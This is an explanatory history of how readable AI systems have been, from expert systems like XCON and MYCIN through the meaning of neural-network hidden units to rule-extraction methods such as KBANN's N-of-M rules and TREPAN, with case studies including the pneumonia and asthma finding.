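XCON, originally called R1, was the best-known commercial expert system. John McDermott and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott explains that it checked customers' orders for VAX-11 computers, added whatever was missing, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components should fit together. DEC's manufacturing staff began using it regularly in January 1980.

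The version of R1, later called XCON, that DEC received in 1980 had about 750 rules, according to Polit in *R1 And Beyond*. It had grown to about 1,000 by the time DEC's engineers could maintain it themselves, which took about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon. It later reached 2,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half of them changing every year, or roughly a dozen every working day.

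Much of this turnover occurred because DEC kept introducing new products, not because the rules were faulty. Any program that configured those products would have needed constant revision. XCON continued to perform satisfactorily, but each change was getting harder to make. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the maintenance a "nightmare" and say one of the main causes was that nothing clearly stated what each rule was for.

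Teaching notes from the University of Auckland translate one of XCON's rules into approximate English and describe it as having something to do with whether a particular disc can go into a cabinet. Its first condition is that the current step involves mounting options in containers. This condition only selects the group of rules that may run at that stage and has no bearing on whether the disc fits. The University of Texas's *OPS-5 Rules* gives an invented rule in the same style, which chooses a power supply if a cabinet needs enough current and has enough room. The rule also requires that choosing a power supply be the active goal, and its actions include deleting that goal and creating a new one for the power cord. To know when this rule will run, a maintainer has to find the other rules that create and delete its goal.

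Clancey found the same fault in MYCIN, a system less than a tenth the size. The rules could contain both facts about computers and instructions about what the program should do next, and the notation did not distinguish them. Each rule was readable, but its effect depended on the others. When several were ready to run at once, the engine chose among them by built-in criteria that appeared in none of the rules.

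DEC responded by designing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier. The product knowledge had become too complex for one person to keep up with, so the developers also divided the rules into modules in which maintainers could specialise. Polit describes a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, for people who would support DEC's expert systems, so understanding the rules evidently took more than English and a knowledge of computers.

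### Rules that no expert wrote

People had at least written XCON's rules, but writing rules was slow. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, mentions one tested rule per person per day as an acceptable pace. The largest rule bases built by hand had not got far beyond 2,000 rules, whereas by one estimate a chess grandmaster knows around 50,000 patterns. Experts are also poor at stating their own rules because, as Clancey noticed, much of what they do has become automatic. They are much better at judging examples. Several researchers therefore had computers derive rules from examples that experts had classified, a process known as induction.

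ID3, an induction program Ross Quinlan developed in the late 1970s, produces decision trees from examples. Each example consists of the values of certain attributes and the correct answer. Shapiro illustrates this with the decision whether to use an umbrella, where the attributes are the weather, whether you are sheltered and whether you are already soaked. The tree first checks the weather. If it is dry or blustery, the answer is no. If it is wet, the tree checks whether you are sheltered and then whether you are soaked, and recommends the umbrella only if you are neither. To build a tree from a large collection, ID3 starts with a small sample, makes a tree that fits it, and searches the rest of the collection for examples that the tree gets wrong. It adds some of these to the sample and builds a new tree, repeating the process until there are no exceptions left.

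A decision tree is as symbolic as a production rule, and every path through it amounts to an if-then statement. Donald Michie, who led much of the early British work on machine intelligence, described a tree that ID3 had derived from every possible position in a chess endgame. The tree was entirely correct and ran efficiently, but chess experts could not understand even parts of it.

Michie's idea of the "human window" helps explain what had gone wrong. A program can play an endgame by looking up every position in an enormous table, which takes a lot of memory and almost no calculation, or it can store very little and search through millions of possible moves. People can do neither, but they can hold a moderate number of patterns in mind and carry out a short calculation with them. A person can follow a method only if it falls within those limits. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room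 to Human Window*, connect the concept to this trade-off between time and memory in chess endgames. ID3's tree was much smaller than a table of positions, but people still could not follow it.

Shapiro illustrates the danger with the Hoogovens steel mill, where productivity fell abruptly in 1975 after the mill installed an automated control system. An eighteen-month study found that the operators didn't fully understand how the computer was controlling the mill. They stood back until something was obviously going wrong and then intervened too late, and productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls.

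Shapiro, who worked at Edinburgh with Michie's encouragement, set out to produce trees that were both correct and "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand a tree and check it by working through any example mentally. In both test problems, the task is to decide whether White can win. In the easier one, White has a king and a pawn against a lone king, and Black moves first. In the harder one, White's pawn is one step from becoming a queen, but Black has a rook, and White moves first.

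Ordinary induction could solve both. Shapiro reports how far it compressed them:

| Endgame | Legal positions | Distinct combinations of attributes | Examples needed for a correct tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 83,622 | 2,412 | 304 |
| King and pawn against king and rook | 209,718 | 3,196 | 175 |

The compression is remarkable, but it didn't make the trees readable. In Shapiro's solution, structured induction, the expert divides the problem into smaller ones before the computer derives any rules. The easier endgame had five, such as whether the pawn can run to the far end of the board before the black king catches it. Each part had its own attributes and examples, from which ID3 derived a small tree that an expert could examine and approve. Another tree at the top combined the answers, treating "the pawn can run" like any other attribute. The harder endgame needed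 nine parts on four levels, covering matters like threatened checkmates and attacks on two pieces at once.

The experts gave the program a few examples, looked at the tree it produced, and added more examples when the tree was wrong. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish chess champion, supplied examples for the endgame with the rook. Shapiro had no database of correct answers for that endgame when the work began, and later generated one to check the results.

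The structured rules classified every position in both endgames correctly, including positions that players of international master standard found difficult. According to Shapiro, people could also understand the rules, and the thesis includes a tutorial manual for the harder endgame. As far as Shapiro knew, nobody had previously written down a full set of rules for that endgame.

Shapiro also produced 50 trees for the harder endgame by ordinary induction, all of them completely correct. So the structure, which came from people, made the rules legible but wasn't necessary for getting the answers right. The computer discovered how to combine concepts such as "threatened checkmate", but a chess expert had to choose the concepts, and somebody had to program the basic attributes. It isn't obvious how the method would work on problems for which experts lack suitable concepts. Shapiro could also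 check every possible case in chess, which no one can do with patients. Without such a check, a tree derived from examples is only guaranteed to be right about those examples.

### How far inspection reached

Tracing was the most dependable way to inspect the older systems. A program can accurately record each rule it applies, whether it has 500 rules or 6,200. But the record is less informative than it looks if some of the rules' conditions serve only to control the program.

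Reading worked well for single rules, and for collections of a few hundred if the reader could consult the people who wrote them. In larger collections, people could still read any rule but had trouble telling what it contributed. Induced trees could be unreadable at much smaller sizes, unless an expert had organised the problem first.

Checking every combination of conditions was practical only for small groups of rules. Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the rows in a table like ONCOCIN's, so a table for twenty conditions would have more than a million rows. Shapiro's endgames were an exception because a computer could list every legal position.

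Repair was easy to demonstrate on one missing rule in MYCIN. It was also possible in XCON, which had thousands of rules, but there it required trained staff and became harder each year.

The older systems mostly could not justify their rules. MYCIN did not include the reasons for its rules, and neither did the other programs that Clancey examined. XPLAIN did include them for part of a program that gave advice about one drug.

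## What learned networks made unreadable

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect every number in it, including the weights. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, compares the weights to the program in a conventional computer. (Connectionism models thinking with networks of this type.) But Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, count all but the simplest networks as black boxes, because people can't easily tell from the numbers what the network is doing.

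Doctors could read MYCIN's Rule 009 because its symbols, such as GRAMNEG and COCCUS, stood for things they already knew. A weight in a neural network connects two units, and a doctor can't dispute it if nobody knows what those units stand for. This problem arises with the hidden units, because nobody chose their meanings.

### Two concepts in two units

Suppose part of a network keeps track of the strength of the evidence for meningitis, a, and for influenza, b. The simplest arrangement would be one unit for each disease, which connectionists call a localist coding. But the network could also store the two strengths like this:

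```
unit 1 = a + b
unit 2 = a − b
```

| Patient | Meningitis (a) | Influenza (b) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Patients A and B probably have different diseases, but unit 1 has the same value for both. Unit 2 has the same value for A and C, although C shows no sign of influenza. Neither unit stands for either disease. The two units together still determine a and b, because a is half their sum and b is half their difference. For patient A, a = (1.0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 and b = (1.0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.2.

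This is a small example of a distributed representation. Later units can use it without a separate decoding step. A unit with a weight of 0.5 on each of these units responds to meningitis alone, and one with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 responds to influenza alone. On a graph with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical, each disease is a direction. More meningitis moves the point up and to the right, and more influenza moves it down and to the right. These directions are at right angles, so neither disease interferes with the other. Two units allow only two such directions, and a network that stores more concepts than it has units must let their directions overlap, which researchers now call superposition.

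The example is easy to decode because the formulas are given. An inspector of a trained network has to discover them, and the numbers may fit more than one reading. Unit 1 could stand for how ill the patient is overall and unit 2 for which disease is more likely, so that each unit has a clear meaning. To choose between these readings, the inspector would have to find out how later units use the values. If a later unit uses unit 1 alone to determine whether to admit the patient, overall illness is at least part of the right description.

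### Five kinds of inspection, applied to a network

The most direct effect is that the system's knowledge is harder to read. MYCIN could list the rules that mentioned a given organism. But in the two-unit example, what the network has learned about meningitis is stored in the weights into and out of both units, and the same weights store what it has learned about influenza.

In one respect, tracing works better in a network than it did in MYCIN, because a log of every unit's value is complete and needs no separate explanation routines. But MYCIN's trace was useful because it picked out a few rules from hundreds. In a typical network of this kind, nearly all the units and weights contribute to every output, so the full trace includes nearly all of them. It also doesn't directly answer a "why not?" question, because there is no list of rules that could have led to the other conclusion.

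Two of the faults that ONCOCIN's checker looked for, conflicts and missing rules, can't occur in a network in their old form, because a network gives exactly one output for every input. An expert could see a gap in a set of rules and fill it, but a network will calculate a risk for a pregnant man by the same arithmetic it uses for everyone else, and nothing in the result marks it as meaningless. Trying every input is no more practical than ONCOCIN's tables were, except for very small networks.

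An inspector who knows the coding can repair the network. Adding 0.2 to unit 1 raises the evidence for both diseases by 0.1. To raise meningitis by 0.2 and leave influenza unchanged, the inspector must add 0.2 to both units. Correcting even one concept therefore requires coordinated changes to several units. If the coding is unknown, the usual remedy is to change the training examples and retrain the network, which can alter every weight.

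MYCIN could not justify its rules either, but a specialist had supplied each one and could at least be asked about it. Nobody chose the weights in a neural network; training set each one to a value that helped reduce the error on the training examples. Whether that is a good reason for the value depends on whether the examples are a good guide to the cases that matter.

### Below the level of concepts

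Smolensky argued that the difficulty of describing neural networks in familiar concepts was more than a practical inconvenience. In the kind of network Smolensky had in mind, the concepts people consciously use are complicated patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Individual units interact according to simple, exact equations, but the interactions between whole patterns are complex, and an analyst can usually calculate them only approximately. A complete, formal and precise account is therefore generally available only at the level of the units, which Smolensky calls the subconceptual level.

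One of the paper's examples is Rumelhart and McClelland's network, which learned the past tenses of English verbs. A person describes the task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network represented each word as a large pattern over fine details of pronunciation, such as a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it. These details are meaningful to a linguist, but an English speaker doesn't have them in mind when saying "went".

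Smolensky compares rules to classical mechanics and networks to quantum mechanics. Classical mechanics is a good approximation in many situations, but the exact laws are those of quantum mechanics. Similarly, a set of rules might describe a network well and still fail on some inputs, because the network doesn't use those rules to compute its output. Smolensky expects rules to describe people's thinking quite accurately when they consciously follow instructions, but only roughly when they rely on intuition, as skilled experts do most of the time.

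The same paper explains why rules are useful. When knowledge is put into words, many people can access it and check whether a conclusion follows from it, and a beginner can apply it. This is why nations write down their laws. An expert's intuition has none of these properties, and Smolensky saw no reason why an accurate model of intuition should have them. If he was right, the features that made expert systems inspectable also helped make them poor models of expertise. Smolensky thought existing rule-based systems were too brittle to model it well.

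Smolensky set out to formulate these hypotheses rather than to prove them, and added that it was far from clear whether networks could handle high-level thinking at all. Later networks have weakened that doubt. The claim about levels is harder to settle. The symmetry network of 1986 did have an exact account in familiar terms. Smolensky's claim allows for exceptions, but it gives no way to tell in advance which networks they will be.

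### Do networks contain separate beliefs?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon drew a more drastic conclusion in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Their argument is about human minds, but it also applies to tracing because it concerns whether one can ask which piece of knowledge produced a particular conclusion.

People ordinarily assume that one can identify which beliefs led someone to a conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have relied on either fact or both, and common sense assumes that there is a definite answer. On this view, beliefs have contents, can be gained or lost one at a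 time, and cause some conclusions while playing no part in others. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity, and point out that models built from production rules fit them easily. MYCIN's HOW command, for example, could show what a particular conclusion was based on.

They then trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set. They trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a set of rules, the extra fact would be one extra entry, but the two networks' weights differed in many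 places, and none of the differences could be identified as the fact about fish.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument in four steps, which in slightly simpler words are:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable part that represents a single statement.
2. Therefore, the representation of a particular statement can't be said to cause anything in the network's computation.
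3. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do cause particular inferences and actions.
4. Therefore, if the best models of the human mind are networks of this type, the common-sense theory is false.

Ramsey and colleagues then concluded that if the mind is such a network, beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. They took no position on whether it is one.

They also considered several places where a network might hold beliefs. One is the pattern of activity in the hidden units, which was (21, 75, 73, 12) when Network A processed "Dogs have fur". They objected that a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas a person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The tendency to produce a pattern does last, but all these tendencies depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that one of them had an effect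 and another did not.

Egan's reply, the main one, is that the second step doesn't follow from the first, because something can be spread out and still be a cause. A gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although its chemical structure may not be a natural unit to a biochemist. Similarly, in the two-unit example, no unit stands for meningitis, yet a later unit with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 responds to the evidence for meningitis and not at all to influenza. Anyone who knows the coding can tell which of the two concepts affected the result. The example is only a partial answer, because it concerns momentary activity, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were asking about knowledge stored in weights. *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (Forster and Saidel, 1994) addresses that harder case. It presents as a counterexample a network in which the same units and connections encode several representations,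 but not all of them are active causes. It is disputed whether the separable parts of this network are truly distributed.

The first step is also less secure than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might encode each statement separately in a way nobody had yet discovered, and that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that this was likely. That was reasonable in 1990, but their case therefore rested on a failure to find such a code in a network they had built as an illustration.

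### Hidden units that people did read

Connectionists had already had some success finding meanings in their networks. Bau says that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wanted a plausible model of the brain, so they cared as much about what a network had learned as about whether it worked. Their 1986 paper described the symmetry network and another network that learned about two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to produce the right relatives. They trained it on 100 of the 104 possible facts.

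Every person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about who was English or who was whose grandparent. The 24 input units for people fed into six hidden units. The researchers examined the weights and found that one hidden unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Most of the hidden units ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree produced similar patterns of activity. What the network learned about one family could therefore help with the other.

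The network represented Colin with six units, each of which also helped to represent everyone else. At least three of the units still had a clear meaning, which an inspector could find by looking for features such as generation rather than for individual people. Units in a distributed code can therefore be readable individually, though not always in terms of the concepts the inspector started with.

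NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg built at about the same time, was much larger. It learned to pronounce English text, taking in seven letters at a time and producing the sound of the middle one, with 80 hidden units in between. Reading those units one by one would not have been very informative, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg calculated the average pattern of activity for each pairing of a letter with a sound. They then had a computer group the most similar patterns together, then the most similar groups, and so on. The vowels ended up in one large group and the consonants in another, though nobody had programmed that distinction into the network. Similar consonants also tended to be close together.

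When they trained NETtalk again from different random weights, the individual units came out differently but the groups were much the same. Ramsey and colleagues had also claimed that the many networks able to store a given fact have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. The NETtalk networks had similarities between patterns in common, though no particular weight. These were patterns of activity rather than stored beliefs, so the finding doesn't undermine the rest of their argument.

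Cluster analysis also showed less than a rule trace would have. It revealed how the network's internal states were organised, but not the steps from a letter to a sound, or whether later units used the division into vowels and consonants. The researchers recognised that division because phonetics already had names for it. Mueller and colleagues describe how other researchers in the late 1980s pruned networks until they were small enough for a person to interpret by hand.

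### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely go home. As part of that project, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used 46 findings from the record of each of 14,199 patients at 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The researchers trained eight methods on 9,847 of the patients and used them to make predictions for the remaining 4,352.

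The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues remarked that it was difficult to see what such a network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that was not in the data. The rule learner produced 738 candidate rules, from which another program chose sets of between 90 and 427. These sets were long, but a doctor could read any rule in them. When the rules disagreed about a patient, the program took a vote among them. When none applied, it predicted death, since wrongly predicting survival would be more dangerous.

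The choice of method made little difference in deciding which patients to send home. Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of one another. The network was not significantly better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that computes a weighted score.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains what happened next. Caruana had also worked on the 1997 study. The paper reports accuracy as AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the best networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a wide margin. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the networks'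 advantage was only about 0.02.

The rule learner had produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant to help decide who should be admitted, and a program that followed this rule would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

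Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so learning the asthma pattern would have improved a model's score. Someone had to read the rule and know enough medicine to see that it made no sense.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or by training without asthmatic patients. But Caruana and colleagues explain that they had no way of knowing what else might need fixing. Pregnant women might also have received especially intensive care, in which case a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers decided that the networks were too risky to use on real patients and went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but it had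 a single weight for asthma, which they could change to zero or make positive.

The worry was well founded. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, which calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

```
score = constant + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + ... + a few terms for pairs of findings
```

Each of the model's 56 contributions is a curve or a small coloured chart that a doctor can look at. The asthma effect appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had been treated earlier or more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference talk, reported the same pattern for heart disease. According to the talk, the 1990s network had probably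 learned the chest pain and heart disease effects as well, but nobody noticed because the rule learner had no rules about them.

On these data, the readable model lost little or no accuracy. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. But the 46 findings were already meaningful to doctors. A model that adds up curves is much less suited to raw images or text, where no single pixel or letter has a meaning worth plotting.

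The dangerous rule came from a different program trained on the same patients, and the researchers inferred that the neural network must have learned it too. Nobody looked inside the network, though the case is often told as if someone had. The researchers had direct evidence about the data but only indirect evidence about the network, which explains how they could have missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. To find out what the network itself had learned, they would have needed a way to derive rules from its weights or behaviour, which other researchers were already trying to develop.

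## Extracting rules from trained networks

Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, took up neural networks because writing an expert system's rules by hand was slow and expensive. *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) describes MACIE, the system to which rule extraction is usually traced. MACIE asked the user for missing facts until it had enough. Although it stored a table of whole numbers instead of rules, it then gave if-then rules as its reasons, which Gallant found "amusing".

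### Rules from a table of numbers

The numbers in MACIE's table are weights learned from examples. A fact counts as +1 if it is true, −1 if it is false and 0 if it is unknown. MACIE scores each possible conclusion by multiplying the facts by their weights and adding the products to a constant. When only one conclusion can be right, it picks the one with the highest score. Gallant gives a small example in which V2 is true and the other two facts are still unknown:

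| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 is 7 points ahead of G2. The unknown facts could narrow that lead by 2 at most, because their weights for G2 and G3 differ by only 1 each, so MACIE rules out G2. G3 is only 3 points ahead of G1, and V3 could change the difference by as much as 9, so MACIE asks about V3. If V3 is true, G1 has 6 points and G3 has none. V1 could change that difference by only 1, so MACIE doesn't need to ask about it.

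The facts that determined the conclusion form a rule: if V2 and V3 are true, then G1. Nobody wrote this rule and MACIE doesn't store it, but it is exactly true of the table, whatever the value of V1. A doctor could dispute such a rule just as they could dispute one of MYCIN's, though no specialist would be there to defend it.

Gallant's main test case was an imaginary lemonade factory with eight gauges that gave false readings between 5% and 25% of the time. The trained network would diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other six fitted the pattern. Someone writing rules by hand would probably write that a bad reading on a hydrogen gauge means a hydrogen fault. In tests weighted toward the more serious faults, the network was right about 81% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the most common answer.

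The lemonade network had no hidden units. Gallant's patent for MACIE, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, shows how the system handled intermediate steps. Its example is an invented branch of medicine in which patients suffer from "poblanocosis" and may need the drug "cacamycin". Poblanocosis has its own row in the table, and an expert can specify which symptoms it depends on. An explanation of the system's conclusion about cacamycin could therefore cite poblanocosis as an intermediate step, whereas the hidden units of a network trained by backpropagation are not named in this way.

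Saito and Nakano (1988) avoided the unnamed hidden units by looking for rules that led directly from inputs to outputs. Their medical diagnosis network had 23 outputs. Although they limited each rule to four conditions, they got more than 400 rules for a single output, according to Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). If the other outputs were similar, the whole network would have needed over 9,000 rules.

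### Sorting and grading the methods

In their 1995 survey, Andrews and colleagues classified extraction methods by how much of the network they examine. A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them. A pedagogical method ignores the units and considers only which inputs produce which outputs. An eclectic method examines the inside of the network, for example to find which inputs matter most, but its rules relate inputs directly to outputs.

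The survey also proposed four criteria for judging the extracted rules, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, sets out:

- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules get right.
- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules give the same answer as the network.
- Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions give the same answers.
- Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

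Counting rules and conditions is a crude measure of comprehensibility. Experts couldn't follow Michie's chess tree, even though it was small compared with a table of positions. Fidelity measures only whether the rules give the same answers as the network, so a set of rules could score 100% while reaching every answer in a different way from the network.

### Two out of three

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, developed a decompositional method that starts and ends with rules. Their program KBANN turns an existing set of rules into a network in which nearly every unit stands for a condition or conclusion in those rules. Heavy weights link the units that the rules connect, and light weights link other units so that training can add what the rules left out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights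 to fit a set of examples, and finally the method turns the adjusted network back into rules.

The simplest way to do that is to take each unit and search for every set of incoming links whose combined weights would switch it on. Towell and Shavlik call this approach SUBSET. A unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ such sets to consider, so a complete search is impossible for all but small units, and the resulting rules tend to repeat one another. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of these repetitive rules amounted to a single statement that at least N of M conditions must hold. They therefore designed a method that looks for N-of-M rules directly. (Their later paper swaps the letters.)

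Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the method on a unit called Z, which has seven incoming links and comes on when its total input exceeds 10.9. The first two steps group links with similar weights and replace each weight with its group's average:

```
A, C, F       6.2, 6.0, 6.0         average 6.1
B, D, E, G    1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2    average 1.1
```

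The third step removes any group that cannot affect whether the unit comes on. If every input is either 0 or 1, the possible totals are:

| How many of A, C and F are on | Total with B, D, E and G all off | Total with B, D, E and G all on | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.4 | Off |
| One | 6.1 | 10.5 | Off |
| Two | 12.2 | 16.6 | On |
| Three | 18.3 | 22.7 | On |

The four small links can add at most 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. With one large link on, they bring the total to at most 10.5, just short of the threshold. With two on, the total is already 12.2, which exceeds the threshold without the small links. The small links never change the result, so the method deletes them, leaving the rule "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z". The original weights give the same result in every row, so the averaging causes no errors here.

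In other units, arithmetic alone may not rule out a group of links. The method then checks whether any training example needs the group and deletes it if none does. The rules can therefore be wrong for an input unlike anything in the training set. The fourth step retrains each unit's threshold to make up for the changes to its weights. The last two steps write out one rule per unit and simplify it where possible.

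The method relies on two assumptions. One is that every unit is almost fully on or off. Suppose A and C are each at 0.8 and everything else is off. The total is then 2 × 0.8 × 6.1 = 9.76, so Z stays off, although under the rule it should come on. If B, D, E and G are fully on as well, the total rises to 14.16 and Z comes on, so the deleted links do affect the result. Towell and Shavlik point out that a small change to the units' activation function pushes them toward 0 or 1, which makes this assumption fairly easy to satisfy.

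The other assumption is that training doesn't change what the units mean, so a unit that stood for a condition in the original rules keeps its label in the extracted ones. Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings were usually stable. But if the original rules lack a concept that the network needs, training may cause an existing unit to represent it, which makes the unit's label misleading. A network that starts from random weights has no labels to keep. Towell and Shavlik say their method is limited to networks built from prior rules, so it doesn't solve the problem of hidden units whose meanings nobody chose.

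### Finding promoters in DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme attaches to begin reading a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 bases long, and a set of 14 rules based on the biological literature. To count as a promoter, a sequence had to match certain patterns at two contact sites and satisfy a rule about the twist of the DNA. These rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, and so classified only half of them correctly.

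Training corrected this, and the extracted rules were about as accurate as the trained network on unseen sequences. They were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET, from a program that learned directly from the examples, and from one that revised the original rules without using a network. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total, whereas the N-of-M method produced about nine rules.

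Some of the nine rules are easier to read than others. One requires at least two of three particular bases and forbids certain others in the same positions. Several still contain weights, so a reader has to count the matches in three groups, multiply each count by a number such as 3.8 or −3.0, and check whether the sum exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but much easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links. The researchers could at least see that the network had learned to ignore the biological theory's rules about the twist of the DNA. Two other programs made little or no use of those rules, which suggested that the theory was wrong about their importance.

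Nobody knew the correct rules for recognizing promoters, so Towell and Shavlik also tried an artificial problem with a known solution. In this problem, a cartoon figure belongs to a class if exactly two of six statements about it are true, such as that it is smiling or holding a sword. They damaged the correct rules in 15 ways and built a network from each damaged version. Seven of the networks couldn't learn even their training examples. For the other eight, whenever the extracted rules classified every figure correctly, they were also the correct rules.

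The extracted rules matched the network closely overall, but much less often when the network was wrong. On the promoter training examples, they agreed with the network about 99% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time when it was wrong. The network can have made very few mistakes on these examples, so the 10% is based on a handful of cases. On a second DNA problem, the rules agreed with the network 93% of the time overall and 31% of the time when it was wrong. Leaving out the network's mistakes is an advantage if the rules are meant for finding promoters, but someone who wants to find those mistakes would learn almost nothing about them from the rules.

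### Questioning the network

TREPAN is a pedagogical method, so it needs no labels on the hidden units. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik use the network as an oracle. TREPAN can submit any input to the network, and it builds a decision tree from the outputs. Since it uses only the network's inputs and outputs, it could do the same for any other opaque system.

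TREPAN first replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's own answers, because its task is to imitate the network. It then grows the tree one branching point, or node, at a time, always choosing the place where growth could improve fidelity the most. For each node n that it might expand, it calculates

```
f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))
```

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of cases reach one node, where fidelity is 0.95, and 10% reach another, where it is 0.70. The scores are 0.02 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the second node first.

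Next, TREPAN chooses a test for the node. An ordinary tree-building program often has only a few examples left at the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate more and have the network classify them. It chooses each test using at least 1,000 cases that satisfy the conditions on the path to that node. It starts with the best test of a single feature and tries to improve it by adding conditions, which produces N-of-M tests like those of Towell and Shavlik. A branch ends when the network gives nearly all the cases in it the same answer. The experiments limited each tree to 15 internal nodes so that people could read it.

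TREPAN picks the value of each feature in its made-up cases separately, according to how common that value is in the training data. With medical records, it might run the network on a case of a pregnant man and use the output to shape the tree.

Craven and Shavlik tried the program on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a successor to ID3 that learns trees directly from the data. The table gives results for cases that were not used in training:

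| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognising promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Recognising DNA that codes for proteins | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Identifying a politician's party from votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, though the difference on the promoter problem was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On the protein problem, TREPAN's tree had 10 internal nodes and C4.5's had 155. Training a network and then building a tree to imitate it therefore produced more accurate and more readable trees on these problems than learning a tree directly.

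The trees were less reliable as descriptions of the networks. For the promoter data, a fidelity of 85.7% means that the tree mispredicts the network's decision in about one case in seven. Because the answer is always yes or no, the two accuracies and the fidelity can be used to calculate how often the network and the tree were both wrong. This happened in about 3.8% of cases, while the network was wrong in 9.4%, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of the network's errors. The same calculation gives about 83% for the voting data, so the problem varies a lot from one task to another.

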